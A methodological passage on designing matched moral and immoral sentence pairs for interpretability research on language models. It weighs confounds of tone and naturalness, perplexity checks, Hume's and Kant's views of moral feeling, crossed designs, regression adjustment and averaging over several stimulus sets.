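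The same thing happens to moral pairs. Suppose that the pleasantness t of a text is the sum of a part that comes from the morality of the conduct, a·m, and a part s that comes from everything else, such as the weather, luck or an emergency:

t = a·m + s

If the two halves of a pair are equally pleasant, the differences between them must satisfy

Δs = −a·Δm

If the two halves of a pair match perfectly in overall pleasantness, their circumstances must therefore differ in pleasantness, unless morality has no effect on pleasantness. In Shirai and Watanabe's written episodes, caring for someone and harming someone differ by 5.58 points in morality and 5.52 in pleasantness, so a is close to 1. A pair whose halves are four points apart in morality would need circumstances about four points more pleasant in the immoral half, which is more than the 3.45 points between their average pleasant and unpleasant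 events. Balancing clauses create this difference through good and bad luck, and other methods create it in other ways.

Researchers who study patients have a partial solution. *Reduction of Pavlovian Bias in Schizophrenia* reports that the patients averaged 12.9 years of education and the healthy participants 14.8. The researchers chose not to match on education because doing so would have made both groups unrepresentative. Instead, the groups were similar in their parents' education, which a participant's illness is unlikely to have changed.

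The equivalent for moral pairs is to match the circumstances and keep any difference in tone that comes from the moral fact itself. An author can check the match by blanking out the words that decide the verdict and asking people how pleasant the rest of each text is. In a good minimal pair the rest is identical, so it matches automatically. The full texts still differ in tone, and the researcher has to measure that difference and test for its effects, but this kind of matching doesn't add an opposite difference in luck or hardship.

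The mildness and odd circumstances of matched pairs matter most when a researcher wants to apply a direction derived from them to ordinary text. A direction from pairs about late warnings and misspent change might work on fraud and assault if the model represents all of these as different amounts of the same thing, but it might fail if serious wrongs involve something that petty ones lack. The researcher can find out only by testing the direction on ordinary wrongs, including serious ones. A direction that captured only tone would pass that test too, so the researcher also needs results on pairs that control for tone.

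### Four rounds on one pair

These drawbacks build up in the following invented example. An author starts with two sentences about a carer and a widow, then revises them four times, making them match more closely each time.

| Round | Moral half | Immoral half | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The carer read to the widow all afternoon and made her supper | The carer robbed the widow | | |
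| 1. Same length and structure | The carer comforted the widow on Sunday | The carer robbed the widow on Sunday | Only the verb differs | Some detail |
| 2. Same verb, no loaded words | The carer spent the widow's pension on her medicine | The carer spent the widow's pension on his holiday | No single word gives the verdict | Only a financial wrong is left, and illness marks the moral half |
| 3. Neutral topic | The carer spent the widow's pension on the widow's groceries | The carer spent the widow's pension on the carer's groceries | Only one neutral noun differs | The wrong looks smaller, and the wording is stiff |
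| 4. Identical words | The carer told the widow before he spent the pension | The carer spent the pension before he told the widow | Word counts can't separate the halves | There may be no wrong left |

Round 1 takes almost no effort, and every author should do it. Round 2 removes "robbed", which would reveal the verdict by itself, and most readers would still condemn the holiday. It also adds a confound, since medicine suggests illness and a holiday suggests leisure. The more pleasant word is now in the immoral version, which is useful for a test but would be a problem if every pair did the same.

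Round 3 fixes this by making both purchases groceries. Each half also repeats one noun, so repetition doesn't show which half is moral. But a reader might now think that the widow pays her carer partly in food, and the moral half says "the widow's groceries" where most people would write "her groceries".

Round 4 would score best on an automated check, because both halves contain the same ten words, which brings the lexical floor down to 0.5. But a reader can no longer tell who owns the pension or what the carer bought. The moral half may not be innocent, since the carer tells the widow rather than asking her, and in the immoral half the carer at least owns up afterwards. The contrast was originally about robbery and is now about when the carer tells the widow. The final words also differ, so a researcher who records only the last token would compare "pension" with "widow".

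Liga and colleagues' rules for keeping or rejecting pairs suggest when to stop matching. If raters would reject a pair after a round of matching, its author should undo that round. This pair would probably pass after round 3 and fail after round 4. The rules don't check whether the sentences sound natural, so a set of pairs also needs a separate measure of naturalness.

### Measuring naturalness with people

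Raters can judge naturalness if they see one half of a pair at a time, mixed with sentences from ordinary writing and a few deliberately awkward ones. The ordinary sentences show how the same raters score natural text, and without that baseline an average of 5 out of 7 is hard to interpret.

It is best to ask raters two questions, one about whether the wording is natural and one about whether the event is likely. "To keep his sister hurt today" is an odd way to describe something that could happen. Offering one's coat to a bored heir in the rain, from another of the compositional pairs, is easy to understand but unlikely. Both would score low on a single question about naturalness, and the author wouldn't know whether to fix the wording or the event. Separate questions also reduce the risk that raters call a well-written sentence unnatural because it describes appalling conduct.

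Researchers should check both how natural the pairs are overall and whether the two halves differ. If both halves score 3 for naturalness and ordinary sentences score 6, the pairs are well matched but unrepresentative. If the moral halves score 6 and the immoral halves 4, awkwardness is confounded with immorality.

Human raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice that 60 of the 200 pairs involve a carer and a pension. Raters also can't tell whether a sentence is unusual for the model under study, which may have been trained on a lot of text unlike anything they read.

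### What perplexity measures

Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is cheaper than ratings and covers the second blind spot. Its main weakness is that it mixes several kinds of surprise. A sentence can score high because it is ungrammatical, contains a rare name, or describes a rare event, such as smuggling water into a war zone, in good English. A low score doesn't guarantee that a sentence is natural either, since clichés are predictable even when nobody would use them in that situation.

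Perplexity also averages over the whole text, which hides small edits. If a swapped word is ten times less likely than the word it replaces and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 21% in a text of 12 tokens but only 6% in a text of 40. Total log-probability is a better measure for minimal pairs because it differs by 2.3 between the two halves in both cases.

Morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.48 in Qwen2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues tested whether rarity could explain this link, since wrong acts and bad grammar could both be unusual in text. They generated variations of the sentences and picked a subset with similar perplexity at every level of grammatical error. On this subset the correlation was still 0.40.

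A simpler calculation from the same data makes rarity an unlikely explanation. Perplexity correlated at −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only at −0.15 (not significant) with the morality ratings. If rarity were the only link between the two ratings, their correlation would be about (−0.59) × (−0.15) = 0.09, far below the observed 0.48. Controlling for perplexity left the correlation at 0.49.

The matched subset may also show some of the unmatching that Meehl described. Ungrammatical sentences are normally more surprising than correct ones. To make them equally surprising, a researcher has to choose correct sentences with unusual content, or errors that people often make. The model's ratings of the matched and original sentences correlated at 0.96 for morality but 0.84 for grammar, so the selection seems to have affected grammar more.

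This subset was not designed to compare moral and immoral text. Someone writing moral pairs would need to match perplexity roughly between the moral and immoral halves. A large gap is a good reason to reread a pair, but forcing every gap to zero would mean pairing unusual wrong acts with odd right ones.

### Is feeling a confound or part of the target?

Cho and colleagues' balanced sets kept a correlation of at least 0.57 between morality and pleasantness, which they explain by saying that moral scenarios are "inherently valenced". This could mean that wrong acts happen to be unpleasant to read about, in which case a clever enough writer could separate wrongness from unpleasantness. It could also mean that finding an act wrong partly consists in having a bad feeling about it, a claim philosophers have argued over for centuries.

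David Hume (1740) argues in book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". He asks readers to look for the fact that makes a deliberate murder vicious. They will find motives, intentions and a death, he says, but no vice until they notice their own feeling of disapproval. His other main argument is that moral judgments can't come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does.

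If this sentimentalist view is right, an author who removes every difference in feeling between kindness and cruelty also removes the moral difference. Hume's view still allows some matching, because he distinguishes between kinds of feeling. Good wine and good music both give pleasure, but the pleasures are different in kind. Moral approval is likewise a special kind of pleasure, which we feel when we consider someone's character without regard to our own interests. A follower of Hume can therefore match two texts for disgust at a dead rat or pity for the unlucky, but should keep the difference in disapproval. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant doesn't separate these feelings, so raters would have to answer separate questions about how unpleasant the scene is and how much they disapprove of the person.

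Hume also accepts that verdicts can differ from the strength of a feeling. We may feel more warmly towards a loyal servant at home than towards Marcus Brutus in a history book, without thinking the servant the better person. We correct for distance, as we do when judging the size of far-off objects. Some passions are also so calm that people mistake them for reason. Two sentences could therefore get the same pleasantness rating and still differ in moral sentiment. An author could set a fraud several centuries ago, which should weaken the feeling more than the verdict, but the other sentence in the pair would then need the same period and vocabulary.

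Immanuel Kant (1785) takes the opposite side in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, arguing that feelings can't provide a common standard of good and evil because they differ endlessly in degree from person to person. Kant describes a philanthropist whose own grief has extinguished all sympathy for others. If this person still helps people in need, purely because it is right, the act has a moral worth that it lacked when helping was a pleasure. Kant accepts that morality involves a feeling, respect for the moral law, but holds that reason produces it, so it is an effect of moral judgment and not its basis.

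On this rationalist view, tone is a confound, and the grieving philanthropist is a good model for a test case because the text is bleak but the conduct is admirable. Kant's other well-known example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, perhaps from honesty and perhaps only to keep customers. The outward act is the same either way, so the two versions make a good minimal pair. However, they differ in how much credit the shopkeeper deserves, not in whether fair prices are right. An author should decide in advance whether the pairs are about the credit a person deserves or the rightness of the act.

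Matching on tone still creates a problem for the rationalist. If disapproval normally causes unpleasant feelings, tone is a consequence of the verdict, just as interrupted schooling can be a consequence of an illness. Requiring both texts in a pair to have the same tone therefore selects unusual cases.

The high correlations between morality and pleasantness don't settle the dispute, because both views predict them. Settling it for people wouldn't answer the question for language models either. A model learns from text in which moral judgments and feelings nearly always go together. Whichever view is right about people, the model could represent wrongness as a kind of unpleasantness, as in Hume's view, or represent the two separately, as in Kant's.

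A researcher can avoid taking sides by deriving two directions, one from pairs that match only in their circumstances and one from pairs whose overall tone also matches. The first direction keeps any feeling that the moral fact produces. If the two directions classify new texts the same way, the dispute makes little practical difference. If they classify them differently, the researcher should report both, because a Humean and a Kantian would each have good reason to call a different one moral.

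### Crossing instead of tightening

A crossed design can deal with a confound without strict matching. Each level of the confound appears with each level of morality, so the confound can vary widely as long as it doesn't predict the moral verdict.

Round 2 of the pension example shows how this can replace further tightening. There, medicine marked the moral half and a holiday marked the immoral half. Instead of changing both to groceries, the author can write all four combinations:

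| | Medicine | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| For the widow | spent the widow's pension on her medicine | spent the widow's pension on her holiday |
| For the carer | spent the widow's pension on his medicine | spent the widow's pension on his holiday |

All four sentences sound natural, and subtracting the bottom row's average from the top row's cancels out the effect of the purchase. Other sets need a male pensioner and a female carer, so that "her" doesn't always mark the moral side. The researcher can also see whether readers and the model are more lenient when the carer needs medicine.

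In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues crossed morality with grammar or price. This worked well because a description of almost any act can contain bad grammar or mention an expensive watch. Tone is harder to cross with morality because cruel acts are rarely pleasant.

Extreme combinations can also be unnatural. With the most errors, the balanced sentence about the market stall begins "The stalls opposites undercut I alls mornings". In the repair test on the main set, 94% to 100% of repairs kept the original scenario at the mildest level of error, but only 28% to 47% did at the worst level, depending on the model. Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to models adding morally irrelevant details, such as "last night".

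Crossing also requires many more texts. Four confounds with two levels each give 16 combinations, and each combination needs a moral and an immoral version, so a researcher needs 32 versions of every scenario. It makes sense to cross one or two properties that are easy to change, such as register or topic, and hold the others fixed.

### Adjusting by regression

Regression requires the least alteration of the texts, because the researcher can use natural sentences and adjust for measured differences afterwards. But the adjustment is only as good as the measurements. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this kind of analysis can produce false positives in nearly 100% of cases, with the highest rates for large samples and moderately reliable measures.

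More data makes a false positive more likely because the leftover confounding doesn't shrink. In the earlier example of a model that responds only to pleasantness, noisy ratings left a false partial correlation of 0.11 between morality and the answers, even in material like the balanced grammar sentences. This correlation would be statistically significant about 14% of the time with 68 independent texts, 59% with 400, and more than 99% with 2,000.

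Researchers can reduce the problem with structural equation models, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommend. These models estimate the noise in the ratings and adjust for it. A researcher who has adjusted for a noisy pleasantness score can claim to have reduced the influence of tone, but not to have removed it. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes how often authors write that controlling for a variable eliminated bias from it.

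### Using several looser sets

The last option is to write several sets of natural pairs, each with different flaws. One set might contain short sentences about money, another long stories about families, and a third formal reports from workplaces. Adding pairs to a single set never reduces its systematic confound b, but adding sets does, provided that their confounds are unrelated. If K sets have the same moral difference m, and their confounds are equally large and perpendicular to one another and to m, the cosine between the average direction and the moral axis is

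|m| / √(|m|² + |b|²/K)

If each pair has two units of morality and three of confound, like the unmatched pairs in the first toy example, the cosine is 0.55 for one set, 0.80 for four sets and 0.88 for eight. An author with time to write 400 pairs would therefore do better to write eight sets of 50 than one set of 400.

Averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the sets share, however. If the wrong acts are grimmer than the right ones in all eight sets, the average keeps that difference in tone, so some sets should reverse it by pairing painful duties with charming swindles. The directions from single sets may also look quite different even when each contains the same moral part. In this example, the cosine between any two is only 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31, so a low cosine doesn't prove that two sets share nothing.

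Variety also protects against findings that hold for only one set of texts. In an early version of the data for Reblitz-Richardson's study, the model's encoding of liberty seemed unstable during training. The instability disappeared once the neutral set contained no sentences with moral content. A second, independently written set could have exposed this sooner. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, blames many of psychology's problems on researchers who make sweeping claims without treating generalisation as a statistical question. Someone who tests one narrow set of pairs and claims a finding about "morality" is making the same mistake.

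| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | Few differences to explain a result | Mild or contrived pairs | Testing a direction |
| Crossed design | Confounds can vary naturally | Many versions, some of them odd | Register, topic and other properties that are easy to change |
| Regression | Works on ordinary text | Noisy ratings leave some confounding | Small differences that remain |
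| Several looser sets | Represents more kinds of wrongdoing | Shared confounds remain | Deriving a direction |

For most purposes, it is best to derive a direction from several looser sets and keep the strict pairs for testing it. Contrived sentences do less harm in a test than in the data that define the direction, because they can still reveal a confound even if nobody would write them. Reblitz-Richardson also describes rewriting the test pairs freely with the same moral content to see whether the probe still works, but left this for later. It would be a good way to find out whether a result from strict pairs holds in ordinary prose.
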